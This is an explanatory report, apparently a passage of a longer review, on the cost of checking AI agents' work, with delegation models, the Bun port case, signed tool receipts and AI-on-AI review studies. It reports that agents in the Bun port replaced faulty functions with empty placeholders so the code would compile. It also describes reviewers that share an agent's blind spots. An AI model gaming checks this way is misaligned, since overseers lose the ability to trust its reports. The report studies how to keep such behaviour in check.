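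Other problems make the size of the effect uncertain. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to record how long a task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. METR decided to redesign its studies because of these problems.

Some later accounts misreport the result. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged, but the estimate went from 19% longer to 18% shorter. METR writes the new figure as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown.

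The best-known evidence that AI slows people down comes from a trial of early-2025 tools, and even the follow-up tested tools from late 2025. Agents can now complete much longer tasks on their own, and neither trial measured that kind of work. Longer tasks should increase the time saved before checking is counted, but a developer who receives a week's worth of code from an agent also has far more to check than one who accepted a few lines at a time in 2025.

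### Faster work and more valuable work

Even people who judge their speed correctly can overestimate what they gain. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April. Their median estimates were that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question about value.

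METR had expected such a difference because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose an analyst uses an agent to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. When asked how long the work would have taken without AI, the analyst says ten hours, which implies a saving of nine. But if nobody would have built the dashboard by hand, AI freed no time, and the analyst spent an hour on something of modest value. The same problem could inflate the 11 hours in Glean's survey and the seven in the survey of scientists.

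METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

### Does checking cancel the gains?

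The claim that it does depends on four premises:

1. Users spend a substantial amount of time checking and correcting AI's work.
2. The savings they report don't already allow for this time.
3. They wouldn't have spent the time anyway.
4. The time is at least as long as the gross saving.

The data support the first premise well: checking took a nontrivial amount of time in all three sources, though they measured it differently and covered different kinds of work. Workers in Glean's survey reported spending 3.9 hours a week on it. Among scientists who save time by using AI, nearly half spend over a quarter of the saved time on checking. Developers in METR's first trial spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

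It is unknown whether people have already subtracted checking time from the savings they report. Survey researchers could find out by asking separately how long the task would have taken by hand, how long the work took to produce with AI, and how long it took to check and correct. Without those answers, subtracting checking time from reported savings may count that time twice.

The surveys also don't measure how much of the checking is extra, since people check their own and their colleagues' work too. If the manager would have spent 30 minutes checking a memo written by hand, only 80 of the 110 minutes spent checking the agent's memo are extra. METR's trials avoid this problem because they compare total time with and without AI, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review. In the first trial, developers spent about as much time on those later changes with AI as without it.

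For the average user, the evidence is against the idea that checking cancels out the time AI saves. Even if the 11 hours saved in Glean's survey are counted before subtracting time spent checking and correcting, those tasks take only about a third of them. METR's first trial found a net loss of time, but AI probably saved no time there even before checking, since the work would have taken longer even without the time spent reviewing AI output. In the second trial, the estimates moved towards a net saving.

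An average time saving can hide many cases in which checking takes more time than the AI saves. The 17% of Claude users who had experienced illusory productivity must include some who lost more time to checking than they saved. This also happens on some tasks, such as a revenue memo that needs a full search for omissions. A worker who uses AI for ten tasks might save an hour on each of eight and lose an hour on each of two. That worker would report a net saving of six hours, but would have saved eight by doing the other two by hand.

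The claim could also be true of a company even if it is false of each user, because workslop saves its senders time but takes up the time of whoever receives it. In Glean's survey, 75% of workers said AI made them more productive, but only 13% said it had significantly improved their organisation's performance. Part of that gap may come from work passed on unchecked, overestimated time savings, or saved time spent on things of little value. In BCG's survey, 58% of the regular users who don't manage anyone said they didn't put the time they saved into more strategic work, and 66% had little or no guidance from their employer on how to use that time.

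## When delegation pays and whether checking is what limits it

A worker can lose time by giving an agent the wrong task. To choose well, they have to compare doing the task by hand with delegating it, checking the result and fixing the agent's mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes this choice mathematically. In its model, two workers with almost equal skills can use an agent in completely different ways, and a worker can gain from using an agent while the employer loses.

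### The choice between three ways of working

The worker can do a task by hand, delegate it unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task from scratch. A delegated task therefore succeeds if the agent gets it right, or if the agent gets it wrong but the worker notices and then does it correctly:

success = a + (1 − a) × D × w

The agent gets the task right with probability a, and the worker, by hand, with probability w. D is the chance that the check detects an error if there is one. It rises with the effort s that the worker puts into checking, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. The cost of a delegated task is

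cost = s + (1 − a) × D × C

where C is the cost of doing the task by hand, which the worker pays only after finding an error. This treats the agent's running cost as zero, as the paper does in its main example. A task done by hand succeeds with probability w and costs C. The worker picks the option with the highest value:

value = gain × success − loss × (1 − success) − cost

### A worked case

In the paper's default example, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, in arbitrary units. The agent succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Suppose also that doing the task by hand subtracts 3 from the worker's total, and that the worker is a good checker, with D = 1 − 1/(1 + 4s).

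- By hand, the task is worth 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 3 = 1.5.
- Delegated unchecked, it is worth 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1. The worker fails more often but does no work.
- Delegated and checked, it is worth 3.1 plus whatever the check adds. Each error caught is worth 0.75 × 14 − 3 = 7.5, because redoing the task costs 3 and has a 75% chance of turning a loss of 6 into a gain of 8. The agent errs on 35% of tasks, so the total is 3.1 + 0.35 × 7.5 × D − s. This is highest at an effort of 0.56, which detects 69% of errors and makes the task worth about 4.35.

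The employer has more at stake. It gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears only 0.3 of the worker's cost.

| | By hand | Delegated unchecked | Delegated with the best check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 75% | 65% | 83% |
| Value to the worker | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.35 |
| Value to the employer | 6.6 | 4.9 | 9.2 |

Delegating and checking is best for both. It even succeeds more often than the worker does alone, because many of the agent's failed tasks get a second attempt.

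Now take a worker who is poor at checking, with D = 1 − 1/(1 + 0.3s). Even at full effort, they would detect only 23% of the agent's errors. The benefit of the first bit of checking is about 0.79 times the effort it takes, so the worker doesn't check at all. They still delegate, because 3.1 is more than 1.5. Success falls from 75% to 65%, and the value to the employer falls from 6.6 to 4.9.

The worker in this result knows how often the agent fails and makes the best choice for themselves, so the result doesn't depend on laziness or misplaced trust. Ordering the worker to check wouldn't solve the problem, because even at full effort the employer would get about 6.1, less than if the worker did the task by hand.

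### Why small differences in skill have large effects

Workers between these two extremes have a detection constant (the number that multiplies s) between 0.3 and 4:

| Detection constant | Best effort | Success | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 68% | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 75% | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 83% | 4.35 | 9.2 |

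All of these workers gain from the agent, but the employer gains only if the worker's constant is above about 0.75. The best checker catches far more errors than the worker with a constant of 1, and spends slightly less effort.

The changes in this table are gradual because every worker in it delegates. The change is abrupt when a worker is almost indifferent between delegating and working by hand. Suppose a faster worker can do the task for 1 instead of 3. Doing it by hand is then worth 3.5, more than the 3.1 from unchecked delegation. This worker does everything by hand when the detection constant is 0.70, but at 0.71 they delegate everything and put an effort of about 0.75 into checking each result.

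This happens because delegating twice as many tasks brings exactly twice the advantage. A worker does best to delegate every task if delegating one is even slightly better than doing it, and none if it is slightly worse. Huang and colleagues show that the jump becomes smoother if delegation carries a penalty that grows faster than the share of work delegated. Real jobs also mix tasks of different difficulty, so a worker would probably switch to delegating some tasks before others.

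The jump leaves the employer slightly worse off. When the fast worker's constant passes 0.70, success falls from 75% to 74% and the value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 7.0, even though the worker has become better at checking.

A better agent can have the same effect. If the fast worker is a poor checker and the agent's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, unchecked delegation becomes worth 3.8 to the worker. Doing the task by hand is worth only 3.5, so they delegate it instead. The task's success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, and its value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

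These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has tested the model's predictions. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate its inputs, using one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients from a study of chest X-rays. The clinician was entirely right on 17 patients working alone and on 15 with an AI system's help, while the AI system alone was right on 14. The AI system's help cut the clinician's average time per patient by about a third. From these figures, they estimate that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI system's errors. The clinician looks like the poor checker, who saves effort but loses accuracy, though a difference of two patients could easily be due to chance.

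### The argument that checking limits the whole economy

Huang and colleagues consider one worker at a time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a much larger claim, which is that people's capacity to check AI's work will limit economic growth. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Their argument has four premises:

1. The cost of having an agent do a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow.
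2. The cost of having a person check the result doesn't fall in the same way, because human time is finite and expertise takes years to build.
3. An agent's work adds to production only if someone can afford to check it. The rest uses up resources and does hidden damage.
4. AI can't take over the checking, because an AI checker tends to have the same blind spots as the agent.

Agents will therefore do more and more work that nobody has the time or money to check, and the amount people can check will limit how much the economy gains.

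The first two premises have formulas:

cost of automating = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost of checking = wage × time until the result is known / experience

Doubling both computing power and knowledge cuts the cost of automating a task to a quarter. There is no comparable way to cut the cost of checking. An expert with twice the experience needs half the time, but if they also earn three times as much per hour, the check costs 50% more. The time until the result is known ranges from milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches to years for an investment in a start-up.

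Catalini and colleagues also expect expert checkers to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing it and agents are taking over the junior tasks they learn from. They cite research showing a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits their argument but doesn't measure anyone's ability to check work, and a shortage of experts would take years to appear.

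This argument depends partly on how Catalini and colleagues define checking. Once a computer can perform a check, such as a software test, they count it as part of doing the task rather than as checking. The checking that remains is then human and expensive by definition. Evidence can still show how much checking is left for people once computers do all they can, and whether that amount is shrinking.

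### The Bun port

Software is the best place to look, because programmers have automated more of their checking than almost anyone else. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out some common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer in charge. The translation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

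This supports the first premise. The more surprising part is how little of the checking a person did:

1. Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them into a guide. They tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
2. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong. Another copy then made the corrections.
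3. The compiler, which turns the code into a working program, found about 16,000 errors. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked through them at once.
4. Bun's existing tests then compared what the program did with what it should do. They make more than a million individual checks on each operating system. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.
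5. When every test passed, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and accepted the new version.

The change added about a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, reading them all would have taken one person 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Sumner read many of the files alongside the originals, but spent much of the time checking the process. At one point the agents were replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders so that the code would compile. Sumner told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed long explanations, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours.

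Sumner lists 19 known errors that got through and broke something that used to work, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Rust removes one kind of internal check from the released program to make it run faster. The translated code had put a step that a feature needed inside one of these checks, so the feature worked in the developers' version but failed in the released one.

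Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and most of his account has no outside confirmation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, stress the importance of independently evaluating such claims. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) provides some independent evidence for Bun. He looked inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found signs that it was running on the new version of Bun.

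The port shows that human checking doesn't have to grow in proportion to the amount of code. But the port was unusually easy to check, because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do and the tests already existed. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. Willison (2026) also describes how developers of the web browser Ladybird began their own move to Rust with a component that had extensive tests. Both projects were easy to check because people had put in the work of writing the tests years earlier.

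### When AI checks AI

The fourth premise, that an AI checker shares the agent's blind spots, is partly right. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If they miss them independently, 9% of errors get past both. If they always miss the same ones, 30% do.

Sumner's reviewers were copies of the same model as the writer, but they still found serious faults, including code that would have freed the same memory twice. Giving them a separate context probably helped, since they couldn't adopt the writer's reasons for thinking the code was right. But the errors that survived suggest a shared weakness, because code that looks identical in two languages could mislead the writer and both reviewers in the same way.

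Unlike the AI reviewers, the compiler and the tests don't predict text, so there is no reason to expect them to miss the same errors as a language model. Sumner's account doesn't separate the contributions of the reviewers, the compiler and the tests, so we can't tell from it how well AI reviewers would do alone. In work without tests, AI reviewers may be the only check, and studies have found them especially poor at noticing omissions.

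### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic's programming is an example of delegation across a whole company. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September 2026 and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the company doesn't specify what counts as a contribution.

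If the code to review grew in the same proportion, an engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing in 2024 would now need 45 hours a day at the same pace. People must therefore be reading much less of each change or leaving much of the reading to tools. But as of the spring, engineers still chose the work, reviewed the changes and decided which to accept, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026).

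The time it takes to read code has not capped how much code Anthropic produces, but it may still limit how much that code is worth. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, 130 research staff gave a median estimate of only about four times as much output. The State of AI reports that Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

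Catalini and colleagues would expect this gap between the amount of code and its value. But agents may also write longer code than people would, or engineers may have them build things that weren't worth building before. The figures also don't show how many errors go unnoticed. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini also compares unchecked work to debt. If that comparison is right, we would expect to see a year of fast growth in code before the unchecked work caused problems.

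### Work that is worth having unchecked

The third premise, that work adds nothing if it is impractical to check, is too strong. An agent that is right 97% of the time produces a lot of value even if nobody checks its results, provided its occasional failures aren't disastrous. As with the rule for checking a single output, the value of unchecked work depends on how often the agent errs and how much harm an error does.

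The model of Huang and colleagues can show how much checking holds a worker back. Take the good checker whose own work costs 3, and compare the value of a task under their best check with its value if checking were free and caught everything:

| Agent's success rate | Value with the best real check | Value with free, perfect checking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 4.35 | 5.73 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 5.73 | 6.70 | 1.0 |
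| 90% | 6.73 | 7.35 | 0.6 |
| 97% | 7.58 | 7.81 | 0.2 |

For this worker, raising the agent's success rate from 65% to 80% helps as much as making checking effortless and perfect. Even with perfect checking, they would still have to redo 35% of the tasks by hand. The benefit of perfect checking shrinks as the agent improves. At 97%, the worker stops checking because it is no longer worth the effort.

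This runs against the idea that checking becomes the limit as agents get better, since checking matters less and less on tasks of a fixed kind. Catalini and colleagues can reply that people will give better agents longer and riskier tasks, on which agents still make frequent mistakes that take longer to find. This is plausible because agents can finish increasingly long tasks. But their conclusion then depends on people moving to longer and riskier tasks at least as fast as agents reduce their errors, and the paper doesn't establish this.

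Someone still has to check a sample of the work to know that the agent is right 97% of the time. How much they need to check depends on how many kinds of task there are and how often the agent changes, rather than on how many outputs it produces.

### Liability, access and organisation

Liability is one of the things that limit delegation no matter how easy checking becomes, because even a correct document may need a person to sign it and answer for it. Catalini expects companies to make money by taking on this risk, promising to pay if their agents' work turns out to be wrong. Murray reports this idea under the name "liability as a service".

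Such a promise would encourage delegation but weaken the reason to check. If an insurer covered the good checker's loss of 6 whenever a delegated task failed, the checker's best effort would fall from 0.56 to 0.26, and the success rate would drop from 83% to 78%. An insurer would have to demand evidence of checking, or charge more to customers who did less of it.

Lack of access also limits delegation. An agent that can't open the mailbox will miss the refund, however skilled the manager is at checking figures. A company may have good reasons to restrict access, such as privacy or security, and these would still apply if checking were easier.

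Organisations also have to decide what agents should work on and reorganise people's work around them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and institutions will adapt more slowly and that their pace will determine how soon AI affects society. That adaptation includes checking, but also training, contracts and new divisions of work.

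Nobody has measured how much each of these limits holds delegation back. A company could find out by changing one at a time, for example by giving some randomly chosen teams better tests and others better access to files, and seeing which delegate more. The evidence from Bun and Anthropic shows that delegation can grow very fast when tests, access and a willing organisation are all present, but it doesn't separate their effects.

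### Work with no clear test

Even in such favourable conditions, agents don't do most of the work on their own. The closest available figure for how much work people delegate entirely comes from Anthropic's account of its own research and development. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from practically none in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company in August.

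Claude took part in a much larger share, about 90%, by doing "large chunks of work under close human direction". If that 90% includes the work Claude led, people were still closely directing Claude in 64% of the company's research and development. This is the company's own estimate rather than a survey of its staff, and an AI developer is not a typical workplace. An accounting firm with fewer automatic tests would probably delegate less.

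The agent's ability, rather than supervision, may be the obstacle in the remaining work. On the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators still rejected most of the best agent's freelance projects, and the limit was mainly the agent's ability to do the work. The same is true of Epoch AI's office tasks, where the staff could tell what was wrong but no model met their standard.

Yet the ability to do a task and the ability to check it are connected. When a program can score every attempt, developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts and reward the successful ones. They can't do this as easily for a market strategy or a course in literature. Catalini and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI will struggle to learn tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a widening gap between how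 well AI does on work with verifiable results and how well it does on open-ended work.

When a task is easy to check, the agent's user therefore benefits in two ways. The agent is more likely to be right, because the developer could train it on similar tasks, and the remaining errors are easier to find. Open-ended work has neither advantage. A manager who asks for a product strategy gets weaker work than one who asks for a bug fix, and has more trouble finding what is wrong with it.

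## Ways to make agents' work cheaper to check

Someone checking an agent's memo has to decide which statements to check, find the evidence for them, and search for facts the memo should include but doesn't. Most available methods make only one of these jobs easier.

### Showing where to look

An agent that marks the statements it is unsure of can save its user from checking all of them. Suppose the revenue memo has 40 statements, two of them false, and the agent marks ten as uncertain. If both false statements are among the ten, the manager can find them in 20 minutes instead of 80. If the marks are unrelated to the errors, checking only the marked statements catches a quarter of the errors on average, and the manager may trust the 30 unmarked statements more than before. Agents in the Princeton reliability tests fell between these two cases.

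The marks also have to change what users do. In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) studied cues such as "I'm not sure…" in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that such cues lead users to check answers, and they found that the cues improved users' experience. People who checked by reading the agent's own explanation reported less trust and reliance than people who went to the sources, but found the process smoother.

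These are users' perceptions, so they don't show which way of checking catches more errors. Higher trust after reading a source is justified only if it is the right source. A manager who traced the $41.5 million to the July spreadsheet would become more confident in the wrong total.

An agent can also abstain when it lacks support, which leaves a gap the user can see. Scoring rules that reward "I don't know" encourage this in training. Sinha and colleagues want a similar rule while the agent is working, so that it acts only if its confidence exceeds a threshold that depends on the risk. They would judge the rule by how many of the agent's refusals were justified and how many impossible tasks it caught. Raising the threshold lets fewer errors through but leaves more work for the user. No threshold helps with the missing refund, because nothing the agent read gave it a reason to doubt.

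### Citations to exact passages

Finding the source of a statement often takes longer than comparing the two. If the memo linked each figure to its spreadsheet cell, checking a statement might take 30 seconds instead of two minutes, and the manager could check all 40 in 20 minutes.

A program can often detect citations to pages that don't exist by fetching every web address in the document. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) reports that a system using this check caught 78.4% of invented sources. The check can fail when a page blocks automatic visits or has changed since the agent read it. Someone still has to read the cited passage, because a real page may not support the statement that cites it. The passage may also be out of date, like the July spreadsheet.

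### Signed records of tool calls

A citation shows where a statement supposedly came from. A record of tool calls lets a program check whether the agent ever looked there and what came back. Basu's system, NabaOS, works like this:

1. The model requests a tool call, such as a search for emails from Alice, and the surrounding software carries it out.
2. The software writes a receipt with the name of the tool, the time, the number of results and key facts such as senders and subjects. It adds digital fingerprints of the input and output.
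3. The software signs the receipt with a secret key. The model has no access to the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a search that never happened.
4. The model writes its answer and labels the basis of each claim, for instance as direct tool output, an inference or an empty search result. Basu adapted these labels from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified sources of knowledge.
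5. A program compares the claims with the receipts. If the answer mentions five emails and the receipt records three, the program flags the claim.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed responses in four languages. Two thirds of them contained a planted hallucination, divided equally among six types:

| Planted hallucination | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
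| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

These rates average 87%, although Basu gives the overall rate as 91%. The system wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses and added less than 15 milliseconds to each. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging any differences caught only 45% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 12% of the clean responses.

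If 50 of 1,000 responses contained a hallucination, a program with an 87% detection rate would flag about 44 of them along with 38 clean ones. The user would have 82 responses to check instead of 1,000, and the program would miss about six responses that contained hallucinations.

Real errors may be harder to catch than the benchmark's. Basu built both the system and the benchmark, and planted the errors by rules such as changing three emails to five, a kind of detail that receipts record. Receipts can't expose a subtly misleading paraphrase, bad reasoning from good data, or wrong data from the tool. The receipt for the July spreadsheet would be valid, and $41.5 million would match it. The labels also depend on the model following the labelling instructions, and compliance ranged from about 85% with open models to 92% with Claude. The system treats unlabelled responses as unsupported.

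A complete record of what the agent did also shows where it didn't look. A manager who sees that it searched the shared drive but not the mailbox has a reason to search the mailbox.

### Preventing gaps before the work starts

The manager could avoid searching for newer versions of ten files if the agent used the right ones from the start. The agent might first ask, "Do you want actual results or forecasts?" Answering takes seconds and could save the half hour of searching. But agents often fail to ask such questions, and if an agent asks about everything, answering takes up the time the agent was meant to save.

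A company can also organize the files the agent searches. The finance team could mark one file as the official source for each figure, have the search tool rank it above drafts, and archive superseded versions. If this took two hours a quarter and saved each manager 30 minutes per memo, it would save time overall once managers wrote more than four memos a quarter. It would also help people who write their memos without the agent.

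The evidence that better sources reduce checking is weak, since Glean's comparison of workers with and without them shows only a correlation. Official sources can also spread mistakes. If someone marks the wrong file as final, every memo will contain the same error, and comparing the memos won't reveal it.

### Tests and checks at each step

Automatic tests are the main reason programmers can delegate so much, and proof checkers do the same job for mathematics. A short program could do some of this for office work, for example by confirming that the memo's regional figures add up to the total and that the total matches the accounts. But it would check only what its author thought of, and it would miss the refund because the accounts don't include it yet.

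Tests usually come at the end, when an early mistake may already have affected dozens of later steps. Sinha and colleagues propose checks during the work:

- **Before a plan goes ahead**, the system checks whether the agent's tools and budget allow each part of it.
- **During the reasoning**, it scores each step for progress, and discards and retries weak ones.
- **Before an action**, it tries the action in a simulation and compares the predicted result with the rules.

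These proposals have no trial results. False alarms are one difficulty, because they add up over a long task. A check that wrongly stops 1% of sound steps would interrupt 63% of error-free 100-step tasks at least once (1 − 0.99^100). A false alarm does little harm if the agent can retry the step, but if each alarm goes to a person, the checks could take more of that person's time than they save.

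### A second model as reviewer

For work without tests, the cheapest substitute for a human checker is another AI model. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey by the research company GWI, which found some UK business leaders fact-checking one AI tool with another. In the survey, 56% of the leaders said they had relied on faulty AI output for an important decision. The headline calls cross-checking "an accident waiting to happen", but the 56% figure doesn't show this because it doesn't compare leaders who cross-check with leaders who don't.

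The simplest reviewer is the same model in a fresh conversation. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with six small open models that answered questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Although they couldn't see whose answer they were judging, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own.

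Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the problem again did not help much. When the first answer was wrong, the second attempt gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time.

A narrower question worked better. The model picked out a visible detail on which the proposed answer and a rival answer disagreed. A fresh copy of the model then described that detail without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the description into a verdict. This test overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the first check had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones. At those rates, the test overturns more wrong answers than right ones only if more than about a third of the accepted answers are wrong, as they were for these models but wouldn't be for a good agent.

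The idea still applies to the memo. The manager could withhold the memo from a reviewer and ask it to find the newest file with third-quarter revenue and report the total, rather than ask whether the memo is right. Comparing the answer with the memo could expose the superseded figure.

### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Developers train their models on much of the same text, so a misconception common in that text can end up in all the models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between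 more accurate models, even those from different companies.

A reviewer approves more of an agent's errors when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the reviewer also gets half of the agent's missed questions wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the reviewer approves 30% of the agent's errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would approve 17%.

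Shared training may not explain all of the agreement. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, and if the answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will agree on answers that are marked wrong. But the pattern extends beyond multiple-choice tests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by another kind of AI judge. *Pramana* (2026) cites research in which AI judges favoured the work of models with a shared lineage.

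The reviewer and the agent also make the same errors because they work from the same material. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a reviewer that has only the code can check it only against itself, not against what the user wanted. Similarly, two models that have read only the July spreadsheet will both accept $41.5 million, even if they were trained differently. For errors caused by incomplete context, letting the reviewer search the files itself probably matters more than using a model from another company.

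### How much a different model helps

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviews of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 64 of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85.

Much of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one, because GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two same-model reviews together. On the 29 pieces of work that allowed a comparison, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no better than the original model. The results also varied a lot between runs. Other mixed pairs found as few as 45% of the errors, and other same-model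 pairs as few as 30%.

The kind of error made a large difference:

| Planted error | Found by the same model | Found by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 48% | 58% |
| Inconsistency | 37% | 53% |
| No way to recover from a failure | 19% | 34% |
| Missing handling of context | 13% | 26% |
| Missing function | 19% | 21% |

In this comparison, GPT-5.4 also had access to the original request, unlike the same-model reviewer, but it was hardly better at detecting missing functions.

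About seven in ten of the two reviewers' findings matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real faults that were already there, but a person has to check each one to find out.

Agreement between two reviewers can make work look cleaner than it is. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the catches are independent, then

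total ≈ first catch × second catch / fish in both

The same method can estimate how many errors a document contains. Song's two reviewers found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common, so the estimate is 56 × 64/35, or about 102. Together they found 85 different errors, so by this estimate they missed about 17, but they actually missed 65. The estimate was too low because both reviewers tended to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones.

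AI reviewers can still be useful for suggesting what a person should look at. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on research manuscripts and concludes that they may help by generating comments under human oversight but aren't suitable for scoring papers or checking figures. Newer models will probably find more errors than the models in these studies did, but two of them may still miss the same errors, since Kim and colleagues found more agreement among the more accurate models.

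### Teams of agents that review one another

A team of agents could in principle check its own work as it goes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to compromise. In each team, one agent managed the project and each of the other eight wrote a part.

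With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. A model's results on one task were therefore of little use for predicting how a team of its copies would do on another.

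On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap shrank to four points after the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, though these differences explained less of the gap on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues call the cause diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each agent stayed within its own part and left the safety of the whole program to someone else.

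Mutual criticism did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models but not others. The most reliable arrangement combined a written safety document from the manager with one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any part of it.

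All the models were from Anthropic, and the tasks tested how agents weigh safety against cost rather than how many factual errors they make. But a memo could have the same gap. If four sub-agents each write and check a section, every section may match its sources while no agent compares the total with the accounts.

### Audits, review time and named reviewers

Companies can also organise human checking better, for example by auditing a random sample of finished work. The sample has to be random because people who pick whatever looks suspicious will miss plausible errors. *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of surveyed executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. Companies without such audits may have similar errors and not know.

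An audit can be thorough because it covers only a few documents. A full check of the revenue memo takes up to 260 minutes: 80 for the statements, 30 for newer files and 150 for omissions. Auditing one memo in 20 this way averages 13 minutes per memo across all 20, about as much time as giving every memo a quick 12-minute check. The audit leaves the other 19 memos unchecked, but it can reveal kinds of error that a quick check never would.

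Small teams will struggle to learn much from only their own audits. If 5% of memos leave out something important, a team needs to audit about 60 memos for a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. At 260 minutes per audit, that takes 260 hours. It makes more sense for departments with similar work to pool their results, and to start again with a new sample when the agent changes.

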